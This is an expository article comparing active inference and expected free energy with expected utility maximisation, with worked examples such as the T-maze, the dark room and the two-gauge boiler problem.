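# Does minimising expected free energy amount to maximising expected utility?

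## What are active inference and expected utility maximisation?

Active inference is a theory of perception and action from neuroscience. Karl Friston of University College London and colleagues developed it from the free energy principle. Roughly, according to Wei (2024) in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, the principle is that everything an agent does in perceiving and acting amounts to minimising free energy, a measure of how badly the agent's internal model fits the world. Researchers have used active inference to simulate reading, eye movements, hallucinations and addictive choice, among many other things (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020, *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*).

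Expected utility maximisation is older and far better known than active inference. An agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility. For each option, it weights the utilities by the probabilities of the outcomes and adds them up, then chooses the option with the highest sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes this as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which means choosing means well for whatever ends one has. Much of economics rests on it, as does reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns to collect a numerical reward. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) traces reward maximisation back to expected utility theory.

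Both theories concern an agent that must act while uncertain about the state of the world. An active inference agent's goals are represented by a probability distribution over outcomes rather than a utility function. The agent prefers the plan with the lowest expected free energy, which is lower when the agent expects to get what it wants, and also when it expects to learn something. Researchers disagree about whether this is utility maximisation in different notation, a more general theory, or a different theory altogether.

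### Decisions with hidden states

Both camps usually compare their agents on partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2024) works through a standard example, the T-maze, in full. The agent starts at the centre of a T-shaped maze. One arm holds a reward and the other a loss, and nothing at the centre shows which is which. The agent can go straight to an arm, where it must stay, or first visit a spot where a cue points to the arm with the reward.

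A POMDP has these parts:

- a set of states s, which in the maze record where the agent stands and which arm holds the reward;
- a set of actions a, with the probability P(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a set of observations o, with the probability P(o|s) of each observation in each state;
- a reward R(s), a number for what it is worth to be in state s;
- a horizon T, the number of time steps the agent plans for.

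"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives an observation o and has to infer the state s from it. If the agent sees the state directly, as in a maze with the reward in full view, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP).

Since the agent in a POMDP cannot see the state, it keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over states. It updates this belief by Bayes' rule after each observation. In the T-maze, the agent begins by giving each arm a probability of 0.5 of being the good one. After seeing the cue, it gives one arm a probability of 1. If it skips the cue, enters the right-hand arm and finds a reward, its probability that this is the good arm rises to 0.98, because in this version of the maze the outcome in either arm is misleading 2% of the time. As Wei notes, the current belief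 contains everything from the agent's history that is relevant to its next choice.

### Surprise, entropy and KL divergence

Active inference borrows its vocabulary from information theory. Three quantities recur, all measured in nats, the unit of information when one uses natural logarithms.

- **Surprise** is the negative log probability of an outcome, −ln P(o). An outcome with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.61. Nobody need feel surprised.
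- **Entropy** is the average surprise of a distribution, and so measures its overall uncertainty. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats; a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.33.
- **KL divergence**, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution Q is from another, P. It is the average, under Q, of ln Q − ln P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. From the 90% coin to the fair coin it comes to 0.37 nats.

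KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is 0.51 nats from the fair coin to the 90% coin and 0.37 nats in the other direction.

### Expected utility

Decision theorists describe an uncertain option as a lottery, a list of outcomes with their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a lottery that gives a 50% chance of $100, a 20% chance of $200 and a 30% chance of $300. If u(x) is the utility of outcome x, the expected utility of a lottery is

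EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The average payout of this lottery is $180, but what the lottery is worth to someone also depends on u, which may be any function of money. Suppose that the prize is all the money a person will have, and that its utility is its square root. Then the lottery has an expected utility of 13.02, while a sure $175 has a utility of 13.23. This person maximises expected utility by taking the sure $175, even though the lottery pays more on average.

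Reward and the utility of reward differ in the same way. The problem specifies the reward, and utility represents how much the agent values it. An agent whose utility rises more and more slowly as reward grows, as the square root does, is risk-averse, meaning that it prefers a certain reward to a gamble with the same expected reward. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, objects that the most direct comparison between active inference and expected utility has treated reward and utility as identical.

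Why should anyone maximise the expectation of u, rather than some other function of the probabilities? The classic answer is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It starts from preferences alone, and assumes four things about them. For any lotteries A, B and C:

- **Completeness.** The agent prefers A to B, or B to A, or is indifferent.
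- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity.** If A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.
- **Independence.** The agent likes A at least as much as B exactly when it likes a gamble between A and C at least as much as the same gamble with B in place of A.

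Independence is the most important axiom. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) illustrates it with two coins that have the same chance of landing heads. Both yield chocolate on tails, but on heads one yields an apple and the other a banana. The choice of coin should therefore depend only on whether one prefers the apple or the banana.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if the agent ranks all lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. Two properties of that function matter for the comparison with active inference.

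Expected utility is linear in the probabilities. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) states the theorem as the existence of a linear utility function over lotteries. If a fair coin decides whether you play a lottery with an expected utility of 4 or one with an expected utility of 10, the combined gamble has an expected utility of exactly 7, with nothing added or subtracted for the coin toss itself.

The preferences also do not fix the scale or zero point of utility. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves every choice unchanged. Similarly, converting Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies each temperature by 9/5 and adds 32, but does not change which objects are hotter than others.

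The axioms also apply to sequences of decisions if the outcome is a whole history of events. Reinforcement learning usually makes the narrower assumption that only the running total of rewards matters. The best-known version is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" (2004), which *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) discusses alongside the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. The theorem's four axioms yield a utility for each history but don't guarantee that it is a sum of rewards, so an agent can maximise expected utility without maximising such a sum. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* needs a further axiom to derive a reward that the agent can compute from its latest experience. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh (2022) show that memoryless preferences lead to a reward at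 each step plus a factor that multiplies everything still to come, and that a plain sum requires a stronger constraint.

### The active inference loop

An active inference agent has a generative model, which is a joint probability distribution P(o,s) over observations and the hidden states that cause them. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues give the example of sensing a heat source, where the feeling of warmth is the observation and the temperature of the source is the hidden state. In perception, the agent uses the model to infer the temperature from the warmth.

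Bayes' rule does this exactly, but it requires P(o), the probability of the observation summed over every state that could have produced it, and in a large model that sum is out of reach. Variational inference, a standard technique in machine learning, gets round the difficulty. The agent takes a distribution Q(s) that it can handle and adjusts it to make the variational free energy F as small as possible:

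F = E[ln Q(s) − ln P(o,s)], with the expectation over Q(s).

This works because P(o,s) equals P(s|o) times P(o). Substitute that into the formula, and F splits into two pieces:

F = KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s|o)] − ln P(o).

The KL divergence is never negative, so the free energy F is an upper bound on −ln P(o), the surprise of the observation. For a fixed observation the surprise does not change, so the only way to lower F is to bring Q closer to the exact Bayesian posterior.

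For example, suppose the source is equally likely to be hot or cold, and feels warm with probability 0.8 if hot and 0.2 if cold. The overall probability of it feeling warm is 0.5, so the surprise when it does is 0.69 nats. An agent that then leaves its belief at 50-50 has a free energy F of 0.92 nats. If it updates to 80% hot, as Bayes' rule requires, F drops to its lower bound, the surprise of 0.69 nats.

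Free energy in this form needs an observation in hand. To choose what to do next, the agent has to score futures that it has not yet seen, and for this active inference uses the expected free energy, G:

The expected free energy of a plan is G(plan) = E[ln Q(s|plan) − ln P~(o,s)], where the expectation is over the states s and observations o that the agent predicts if it follows the plan.

The formula for G resembles the one for F but differs in three ways. F uses an observation the agent has already made, whereas G averages over possible future observations. The agent lowers F by changing its beliefs and lowers G by changing its plan. G also replaces the model P with the preference distribution P~, which gives high probability to the outcomes the agent wants. *From Representation to Enactment* (2025) describes G as the free energy expected under a plan, a common description that *Active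 inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) cautions is not entirely correct.

Expected free energy, G, measures the mismatch between the future an agent predicts and the future it prefers, and is reduced for plans that should reveal hidden states. It can be split into risk, the divergence of predicted from preferred outcomes, and ambiguity, the uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the agent knew the state. Lower values of G, risk and ambiguity are better.

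When the agent can see the state, ambiguity is zero and G is a KL divergence. Take an animal whose preference distribution gives 0.9 to being warm and 0.1 to being cold. If it stays where it is, it will be warm with probability 0.5, and G is 0.51 nats. If it walks to a sunny rock, it will be warm with probability 0.8, and G is 0.04 nats, so walking is better.

The whole cycle, as van Oostrum and colleagues set it out, runs like this:

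1. The agent receives an observation and updates its belief about the current state.
2. For every available plan, it predicts the states and observations that would follow, and computes G.
3. It gives each plan a probability proportional to exp(−G) and draws one.
4. It carries out the first action of that plan, throws the rest away, and starts again.

Because of the third step, the agent does not always take the best plan. The animal above would walk to the rock 61% of the time and stay put 39% of the time. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues describe a further parameter that multiplies G before this step. As it grows, the probability of choosing the plan with the lowest G approaches 1. The theory takes the same form in *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025), where beliefs minimise F and a plan's prior probability depends on its G.

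### Open-loop and closed-loop planning

The plans in the cycle above are fixed sequences of actions, such as "go to the cue, then to the left arm". Scoring such sequences is called open-loop planning. Closed-loop planning scores rules that let later actions depend on earlier observations, such as "go to the cue, then to whichever arm it points to".

The difference can change what an agent does first. Suppose someone is walking home from the station in the evening. The way through the park takes 10 minutes, but the keeper locks one of its two far gates each night, and the walker can see which one only from the fork inside the park. A walker who heads for the locked gate has to turn back and go around, which takes 40 minutes in all. The main road always takes 20 minutes.

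An open-loop planner compares three fixed sequences. "Park, then left gate" takes 10 minutes half the time and 40 minutes the other half, so 25 on average. "Park, then right gate" also averages 25. The road takes 20, so the planner chooses it. A closed-loop planner also considers "park, then whichever gate is open", which always takes 10 minutes, so it chooses the park.

The case follows one in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026), where an obstacle blocks one of two passages on a short route. Nuijten and de Vries stress that replanning cannot replace closed-loop planning. An active inference agent replans at every step, and if it were at the fork it would look up and take the open gate. But at the station it compares 25 minutes with 20, so it never reaches the fork.

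Standard active inference is open-loop in this sense. Van Oostrum and colleagues illustrate this with the T-maze. When the agent scores "cue, then left arm" at the outset, it predicts a reward half the time and a loss half the time, although it will know where the reward is by the time it has to pick an arm. Wei attributes this to the agent deriving each predicted belief from the one before, without allowing for what it will have seen in between. A later variant, sophisticated inference, plans in a closed loop. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes the agent as searching a tree of possible futures and modelling how its beliefs will change along each branch.

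In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a rule that takes a state or belief and returns an action, but in active inference papers the word often means a fixed sequence of actions. Both van Oostrum and colleagues and Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues point out this difference. Calling the sequence a plan and keeping "policy" for the rule is less confusing. The benchmark for reward-seeking is then the Bayes-optimal policy, which is the closed-loop policy with the highest expected total reward, given what the agent now believes and how future observations will change those beliefs.

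### Three answers on offer

The most ambitious answer is that expected utility maximisation is a special case of active inference. Kuhn calls this claim "the subsumption thesis", and Friston, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues have put it forward in several papers. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues write that removing the terms that deal with uncertainty from expected free energy, G, leaves the expected utility of economics. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) hold that active inference "englobes the principles of expected utility theory". Friston and colleagues add in their 2025 paper that no value function defined on states alone can account for information-seeking, because how much there is to learn depends on what the agent already believes.

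Wei instead argues that expected free energy (G) approximates Bayes-optimal reward seeking. A Bayes-optimal agent already gathers information whenever doing so will bring it more reward later. An agent that plans in an open loop overlooks that benefit, and the reward for information in G partly compensates for this.

The remaining answer is that the two objectives are different and neither contains the other. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) supplies part of the case, though it is about the origin of G rather than utility theory. They argue that G is not simply "the free energy in the future", and that what they regard as the more natural way to extend F to future events discourages exploration. Kuhn, coming from economics, agrees in part. Kuhn finds that an expected utility maximiser with limited deliberation behaves exactly like an active inference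 agent in an MDP, and slightly differently in a POMDP.

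## How can a prior belief take the place of a utility function?

In active inference, the preference distribution describes what an agent wants to happen. Friston and his colleagues call it a prior belief, although probabilities usually describe what an agent thinks will happen. They arrived at this usage through an account of movement that predates expected free energy by several years.

Variational free energy depends on the agent's beliefs and its sensations, so an agent can lower it by revising the beliefs or by acting to change the sensations. Which it does depends on how firmly it holds the belief. Suppose an animal expects its body temperature to be 37°C but senses 35°C, with a measurement error whose standard deviation is 1 degree. If the expectation is loose, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, Bayes' rule moves the belief to 35.02°C, close to the sensed temperature. If the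 expectation is tight, with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, the belief moves only to 36.98°C. The animal can then close the remaining gap only by changing what it senses, by shivering or moving into the sun.

Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, built simulated agents on this principle. One of them firmly expected to travel along a Lorenz attractor, a looping path from chaos theory. Its environment contained no such motion, and anything left alone there came to rest. The agent drove itself around the loops anyway, and kept to its course when outside forces pushed it. With its actions switched off, the same forces moved it about at random near the resting point. The agent's model did not represent action. It generated predictions, and the agent acted to fulfil them.

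They also solved the mountain-car problem, a standard test in which a weak car must back up one slope to gather speed for the other. They conclude that they "do not need to invoke the notion of reward, value or utility". That is true of their equations, but they still set the agent's goal by choosing what it learned to expect. According to Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, the researchers first showed the agent the correct sequence while it was unable to intervene, and only then let it act.

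### The dark room

Friston and colleagues argued in 2009 that a creature that acts to avoid surprise could spend a night asleep in a dark, silent room, but that staying there would eventually lead to dehydration or low blood sugar, which are surprising states. They were answering the objection that such a creature would do best in the room because nothing unexpected happens there. They report that friends and colleagues invariably raise this objection when they first meet the theory.

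*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* argues that surprise is always relative to a model. An agent minimises the surprise of its observations given what a creature of its kind expects, which is different from seeking out whatever is most predictable. Thirst can therefore be surprising even to a creature that has been getting steadily thirstier, because creatures of its kind expect not to be thirsty.

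Suppose an animal can stay in a room, where it always observes darkness, or go out, where it observes food with probability 0.6 and rain with probability 0.4. If only predictability counts, it stays, because the entropy of its observations is zero in the room and 0.67 nats outside. If it instead minimises average surprise under a prior of 0.02 for darkness, 0.78 for food and 0.20 for rain, it leaves, because the average is 3.91 nats in the room and 0.79 outside. With a prior of 0.90 for darkness and 0.05 for each of the others, the averages are 0.11 nats in the room and 3.00 outside, so it stays. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the same point about species, noting that people do not expect to spend long periods in dark rooms, although a bat might.

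The reply answers the objection as stated by giving the prior the role that a dislike of darkness would have in any other theory, so the content of the prior matters a great deal. Some defenders have said that people leave the dark room because they hold optimistic beliefs about what is outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* rejects this version because a creature that seeks out dark rooms also acts on its expectations, and those expectations are not optimistic.

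The prior must also stay fixed despite what the animal observes. An animal that updated it by Bayes' rule would, after enough weeks in a dark room, come to expect darkness and stay there.

### From cost functions to preferences

Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, apply the idea to the Markov decision processes of reinforcement learning. They object that the usual approach is circular, because it defines optimal behaviour as whatever maximises value, and value as whatever optimal behaviour maximises. They replace reward with prior beliefs. The agent expects its state to change in ways that would minimise its costs, and it acts so that its observations match this expectation. They show that any optimal policy can take this form.

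Using such a prior does not fully avoid utility, because to write it down one must first know which changes of state minimise the cost. Friston and colleagues acknowledge this and say they aim to accommodate optimal control within active inference, not replace it. They respond to the circularity by suggesting that evolution may select priors much as a statistician selects models, though an economist could also say that evolution may select utilities in this way.

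In 2013, *The anatomy of choice*, by Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, shifted the prior from states to choices: the agent believes a priori that its actions minimise the KL divergence between the states it desires and the states it can attain. As far as Junker and colleagues know, expected free energy first appeared in the 2015 paper on epistemic value. That paper still described preferred outcomes, in a passage they quote, as "simply outcomes one expects, a priori, to be realized through behavior".

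However, the 2009 agent had a single stream of predictions and acted to fulfil them moment by moment, while the 2015 agent compares the predicted results of each plan with the outcomes it prefers. The later agent can therefore expect one outcome and prefer another.

### Turning utilities into probabilities, and back

To turn a utility function u into a preference distribution, raise e to the power of each utility and divide by the total so that the results sum to 1:

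P~(o) = exp(βu(o)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(βu(o)) over all outcomes.

The number β is the preference strength. The larger it is, the more the distribution concentrates on the best outcomes. To go back, take logarithms. With β = 1,

u(o) = ln P~(o) + ln Z,

so utility is the log of the preference probability plus a constant.

*Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) shows that a plan's expected utility equals the expected log preference probability of its predicted outcomes, plus ln Z. Suppose that a bad outcome has utility 0, a good one has utility 1, and a plan leads to the good one with probability 0.7. The plan's expected utility is then 0.7. The preference probabilities are 0.27 for the bad outcome and 0.73 for the good one, and their logs are −1.31 and −0.31. These logs average −0.61 under the plan, and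 adding ln Z, which is 1.31, gives 0.7 again.

In active inference, pragmatic value is the expected log preference probability of future observations. Since ln Z is the same for every plan, an agent that scored plans by pragmatic value alone would maximise expected utility. Expected free energy complicates this equivalence because it also counts information gain, the expected change in the agent's beliefs about hidden states.

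### Why the scale of utility matters

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves the zero point and the scale of utility open, but the scale affects the probabilities that utilities are converted into, while the zero point does not. Adding 100 to every utility multiplies every exp(u) by the same factor, which cancels when one divides by Z. Multiplying every utility by 10 changes the distribution. Utilities of 0 and 1 give probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73, whereas utilities of 0 and 10 give 0.00005 and 0.99995.

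An expected utility maximiser treats these as the same preferences. An expected free energy agent does not, because it weighs its preferences against information, measuring both in nats. Suppose someone has rolled a die under a cup. The agent can either have the good outcome and never see the die, or have the bad outcome and look under the cup. The roll has no consequences, and the agent has no preference about which face is up or whether it sees one. Looking yields ln 6 ≈ 1.79 nats of information.

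| Utilities (bad, good) | Preferences (bad, good) | Expected utility maximiser | Expected free energy agent, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0.27, 0.73 | Takes the good outcome | Takes the bad outcome and looks |
| 100, 101 | 0.27, 0.73 | Takes the good outcome | Takes the bad outcome and looks |
| 0, 10 | 0.00005, 0.99995 | Takes the good outcome | Takes the good outcome |

In the first two rows the bad outcome costs 1 nat of pragmatic value, and the look at the die more than makes up for it. In the last row it costs 10. In general, a nat of information is worth 1/β units of utility to this agent, so anyone who specifies β has fixed an exchange rate between getting what the agent wants and finding things out. (As β grows without limit, information counts for less and less beside the preferences.)

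The utility function cannot determine β, because its scale is arbitrary. Imohiosen, Watson and Peters (2020), in *Active Inference or Control as Inference?*, meet the same problem when they convert the costs of a control problem into probabilities. The conversion does not change the control problem, but its scale factor is the "key unknown", which their algorithm has to estimate along with the other unknowns. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, contrast two ways of getting β. If an agent maximises utility under a limit on how much information it can process, the limit determines β. If one instead starts from a distribution, one can always write it as the exponential of some quantity times some β, but that does not explain why the quantity or β should exist.

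Some utility functions have no preference distribution because Z is infinite. This can happen only with infinitely many outcomes or infinite utilities, and nearly all the simulations have neither. If a prize can be any whole number of dollars and utility rises with money, even as slowly as the logarithm, the sum that defines Z grows without limit. Indifference between infinitely many separate outcomes has no preference distribution either, because no uniform distribution over them exists. For Z to be finite, utility has to fall towards minus infinity quickly enough. If the nth outcome has a utility of −ln n, then Z is finite when β is 2 and infinite when β is 1, so whether a preference distribution exists can depend on the scale. Bodily needs don't cause this problem, since a utility that drops with the square of the distance from 37°C gives a bell curve.

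Converting preference probabilities back into utilities would give an outcome with zero probability a utility of minus infinity. The continuity axiom excludes this, because an agent with such a utility would refuse any gamble that included the outcome, however small its probability.

### Control as inference

Researchers in machine learning also turn rewards into probabilities, but they put them in a different part of the model. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) compares their method, control as inference, with active inference. Control as inference leaves the agent's model of the world unchanged and adds a variable that records whether the agent has succeeded. The probability of success in a given state is exp(reward), with rewards of zero or less so that it never exceeds 1. The agent then assumes that it has succeeded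 and uses Bayes' rule to work backwards to the actions that would have made success likely. Active inference adds no variable and instead changes the probabilities of the observations themselves, so that the model assigns more probability to the rewarding ones.

The animal in the earlier example prefers warm to cold by 0.9 to 0.1, and is warm with probability 0.5 where it is and 0.8 on the sunny rock. This time it can also choose a burrow that is always warm. Control as inference treats 0.9 and 0.1 as the probabilities of success when warm and when cold. The probability of success is then 0.50 for staying, 0.74 for the rock and 0.90 for the burrow, so the burrow is the most likely choice. An expected utility maximiser would also choose it.

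An active inference agent that can see its state compares distributions instead. G is 0.11 nats for the burrow and 0.04 for the rock because, by this measure, the rock's 80% chance of warmth is closer to the preferred 90% than the burrow's 100% is. The agent prefers the rock, which leaves it cold one time in five. Gottwald and Braun see the main difference between the approaches as whether an agent should match the desired distribution or simply choose actions that lead to outcomes with a high desired probability. The scale of utility matters here too. Doubling the animal's utilities changes its preferences to 0.99 and 0.01, which lowers G to 0.01 for the burrow and raises it to 0.39 for the rock, so the animal goes to the burrow.

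Millidge and colleagues argue that where a model encodes value also changes how the agent explores. The objective they derive for active inference rewards information gain, but the one for control as inference does not, so a control-as-inference agent explores only by acting somewhat at random.

Imohiosen and colleagues see the success variable as just a device for handling any cost function, and think its importance has been overstated. They present active inference as control as inference under partial observability, with costs that depend on observations. Their observation model describes measurement noise up to the present and the agent's costs from then on. In a linear test problem, their method recovered the standard optimal controller. But their equivalence is narrower than it looks, because they score the future by variational free energy, as though the desired observations had already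 arrived. That formula has no reward for information, so the comparison leaves out the feature that most interests Millidge and colleagues.

Gottwald and Braun help to explain why the two papers disagree. There is more than one way to combine a desired distribution with a model of the world, and first principles don't determine which one to use. One method multiplies the desired distribution directly into the model, which is the same as control as inference. The more popular method uses expected free energy to set the prior probability of each action. In Gottwald and Braun's simulations of simple grid worlds, the proposals behaved very differently from one another.

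### Does the bias spoil the agent's predictions?

Millidge and colleagues describe active inference as "contaminating" an accurate model with value. If this were all that happened, an animal that used its preferences to forecast the weather would give itself a 90% chance of being warm wherever it went, and would have no reason to walk to the rock. The agents of 2009 did need something of this kind, since a hungry animal had to go on expecting a full stomach. Junker and colleagues cite the philosopher Wanja Wiese, in whose view adaptive action on this account involves systematic misrepresentations of the environment.

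The usual defence is that the later agents keep two models, one of what they expect and one of what they prefer. Junker and colleagues point to how modellers write the programs. Table A holds the probability of each observation in each state, table B holds the probability that one state leads to another, and a separate table, C, holds the preferences. An agent that prefers to see red but explores an environment where everything is blue learns to expect blue and still prefers red.

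This is a good defence of expected free energy as researchers normally compute it. The predictions in the formula for G come from A and B, and the preference distribution P~ only scores them. A wrong preference can therefore send the agent to the wrong place, but it does not distort the forecast of what the agent will find there.

In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer (2025) grants that many simulations specify the preference distribution separately from the predictive model, and that in practice it then works much like a reward function, but he writes that this "is not a deep feature of active inference". In the formulation he points to, the preferences come from the same model that makes the predictions, averaged over the agent's possible actions. The agent compares what it would see after a particular action with what it expects to see in general.

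If we leave out the burrow and the animal's prior gives equal weight to staying put and going to the rock, its model gives warmth an average probability of 0.65, which is now also the probability it prefers. G is 0.047 for staying and 0.054 for the rock, so the animal slightly favours staying, even though it is colder there. If its prior gives 90% of the weight to the rock, the preferred probability of warmth rises to 0.77 and the animal clearly favours the rock. One model can therefore supply both predictions and preferences, but the goal has to come from the agent's habits or the structure of the model. A modeller who starts from a utility function would have to work out which habits express it.

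### Can a desire be a belief?

Philosophers had been arguing over the same point in other terms. On the Humean theory of motivation, beliefs alone never move anyone to act. An agent ought to change a belief that doesn't match the world, whereas an unmet desire gives it a reason to change the world. Active inference is one of the predictive processing theories, which aim to explain the mind through prediction alone and so seem to leave no room for desires.

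Colin Klein objects, in Junker and colleagues' summary, that predictions alone do not motivate, and that an agent choosing between actions needs some measure of their worth. In 2020 he made a more specific argument. Suppose I drink because I predict that I drink water when I am thirsty. This prediction has to withstand contrary evidence, or a long walk without water would teach me that I don't drink when thirsty. But it also has to give way at once when I learn that the water is contaminated. Adding exceptions for contaminated water and every other circumstance in which drinking is a bad idea would make the belief impossibly complicated. A person with separate desires can stop wanting the water without changing their beliefs about when they drink.

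Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) also held that a theory without distinct beliefs and desires leaves central parts of thought and behaviour unexplained. Andy Clark replied that desires are predictions that differ from other predictions in their timescale and in the weight the brain gives them.

Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer were more conciliatory. They separated the theory's account of motor control, which does not need desires, from its account of decisions, where they found terms that encode what an agent desires and how strongly. Junker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. A preference distribution guides the choice of action, does not change when the world fails to match it, and changes independently of beliefs about the environment. Philosophers identify desires by these features. Calling the distribution a prior belief, as its inventors do, does not settle whether it is a desire, because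 "belief" in Bayesian statistics means any probability distribution over states. Junker and colleagues conclude that the theory cannot explain all of agency with a single kind of mental state.

This seems right about how expected free energy works. It also answers Klein's water example, at least in principle, because the agent changes C and leaves A and B as they are. But Junker and colleagues note that few researchers have written down rules for changing C.

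Behaviour alone can't settle whether a prior is a belief or a desire. Rosas and colleagues describe a conversion, due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, that changes an agent's probabilities and utilities together without changing its choices. For example, suppose one agent gives itself a 1/2 chance of a prize worth 1 and otherwise expects nothing. Its converted counterpart puts the chance at 2/3 and the value of the prize at 1/2. If the same rule is used to convert every option, the two agents rank all the options alike. Beliefs differ from desires in how they change with experience, which is the subject of Klein's argument and the three tables.

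Hemmatian, Varshney and colleagues (2023), in *The utilitarian brain*, a viewpoint article in *Cortex*, argue that no theory can fully reduce utility to free energy. They dispute the claim that a valuable state is one the agent expects to occupy. They point out that designers of cancer tests accept many false alarms in order to miss few tumours, though a tumour is the less expected finding in routine screening, and that people have died for political causes they knew to be hopeless. They also imagine someone choosing between a familiar, decent restaurant and a new one that is equally likely to be terrible or great. Curiosity favours the new restaurant, while avoiding prediction errors favours the old one, and the free energy principle does not by itself determine which should count for more. An agent with a preference distribution can settle the choice, but its answer depends on β, and therefore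 on how much the agent cares about good food.

Hemmatian and colleagues exempt models that include a separate distribution of prior preferences, because these do not involve the reduction. Such a model can assign a missed tumour a preference probability of one in a million and a false alarm one in a hundred, which makes the miss worse by 9.2 nats, however rare tumours are. The criticism therefore does not apply to expected free energy in its usual form, which takes a utility function as an input under the name of a prior. Kiefer's single model has no such input, so it would have to derive the same 9.2 nats from what the agent already expects to happen.

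## What does each part of expected free energy make an agent do?

Researchers usually write expected free energy, G, as a sum of two terms, in one of two ways. In the first, a plan's G falls with its pragmatic value and information gain, and in the second, it rises with the plan's risk and ambiguity. Both give the same G when the agent's preferences are over observations and it updates its beliefs exactly.

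### Deriving the two sums

Expected free energy is G = E[ln Q(s|plan) − ln P~(o,s)]. The formulas below omit the plan because every Q in them is a prediction under some plan.

The definition needs a preference P~(o,s) over pairs of observations and states, but modellers often specify only a preference P~(o) over observations. They fill in the rest with Q(s|o), the agent's own posterior, which is what it would believe about the state after observing o. Then P~(o,s) = P~(o)Q(s|o), and

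G = E[ln Q(s) − ln Q(s|o) − ln P~(o)]

= −E[ln Q(s|o) − ln Q(s)] − E[ln P~(o)]

= −(information gain) − (pragmatic value).

Information gain is the KL divergence from the updated belief to the earlier one, averaged over the observations that the agent expects.

The other sum follows from Bayes' rule, Q(s|o) = P(o|s)Q(s)/Q(o). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives ln Q(s) − ln Q(s|o) = ln Q(o) − ln P(o|s). With this substitution, the first line above becomes

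G = E[ln Q(o) − ln P(o|s) − ln P~(o)]

= E[ln Q(o) − ln P~(o)] + E[−ln P(o|s)]

= risk + ambiguity.

Van Oostrum and colleagues give the same proof for whole sequences of observations.

### Two gauges

Suppose a boiler is equally likely to be safe (context A) or overheating (context B), and an agent must choose which of two gauges to read. The good gauge reports the context correctly with probability 0.9, and the broken one with probability 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The agent prefers to read "safe", so its preference distribution gives 0.8 to that reading and 0.2 to "overheating".

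Each gauge will read "safe" half the time, so the pragmatic value is 0.5 ln 0.8 + 0.5 ln 0.2 = −0.916 nats for both. The agent starts with a 50-50 belief, whose entropy is 0.693. The good gauge will move it to 90-10 one way or the other, with an entropy of 0.325, so the information gain is 0.368. The broken gauge will leave the belief unchanged, so its information gain is zero.

The other sum is risk plus ambiguity. Risk measures how far the predicted 50-50 readings are from the preferred 80-20, and is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.223 for both gauges. Ambiguity is the entropy of the reading given the context.

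| Nats | Good gauge | Broken gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic cost | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Information gain | 0.368 | 0 |
| **G = cost − gain** | **0.548** | **0.916** |
| Risk | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Ambiguity | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| **G = risk + ambiguity** | **0.548** | **0.916** |

An agent that maximises the expected utility of the reading is indifferent between the gauges, whatever its utilities, because each reading is as likely from one gauge as from the other. The expected free energy agent prefers the good gauge, and picks it 59% of the time if it draws plans with probability proportional to exp(−G). This comparison covers a single step. An expected utility maximiser that could then shut the boiler down would also have a reason to prefer the good gauge.

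The reward for information can also outweigh a difference in how often the gauges read "safe". Suppose someone adjusts the broken gauge to read "safe" more often, whatever the boiler is doing. The expected utility maximiser prefers the broken gauge as soon as it reads "safe" more than half the time, but the expected free energy agent keeps to the good gauge until the broken one reads "safe" about 77% of the time.

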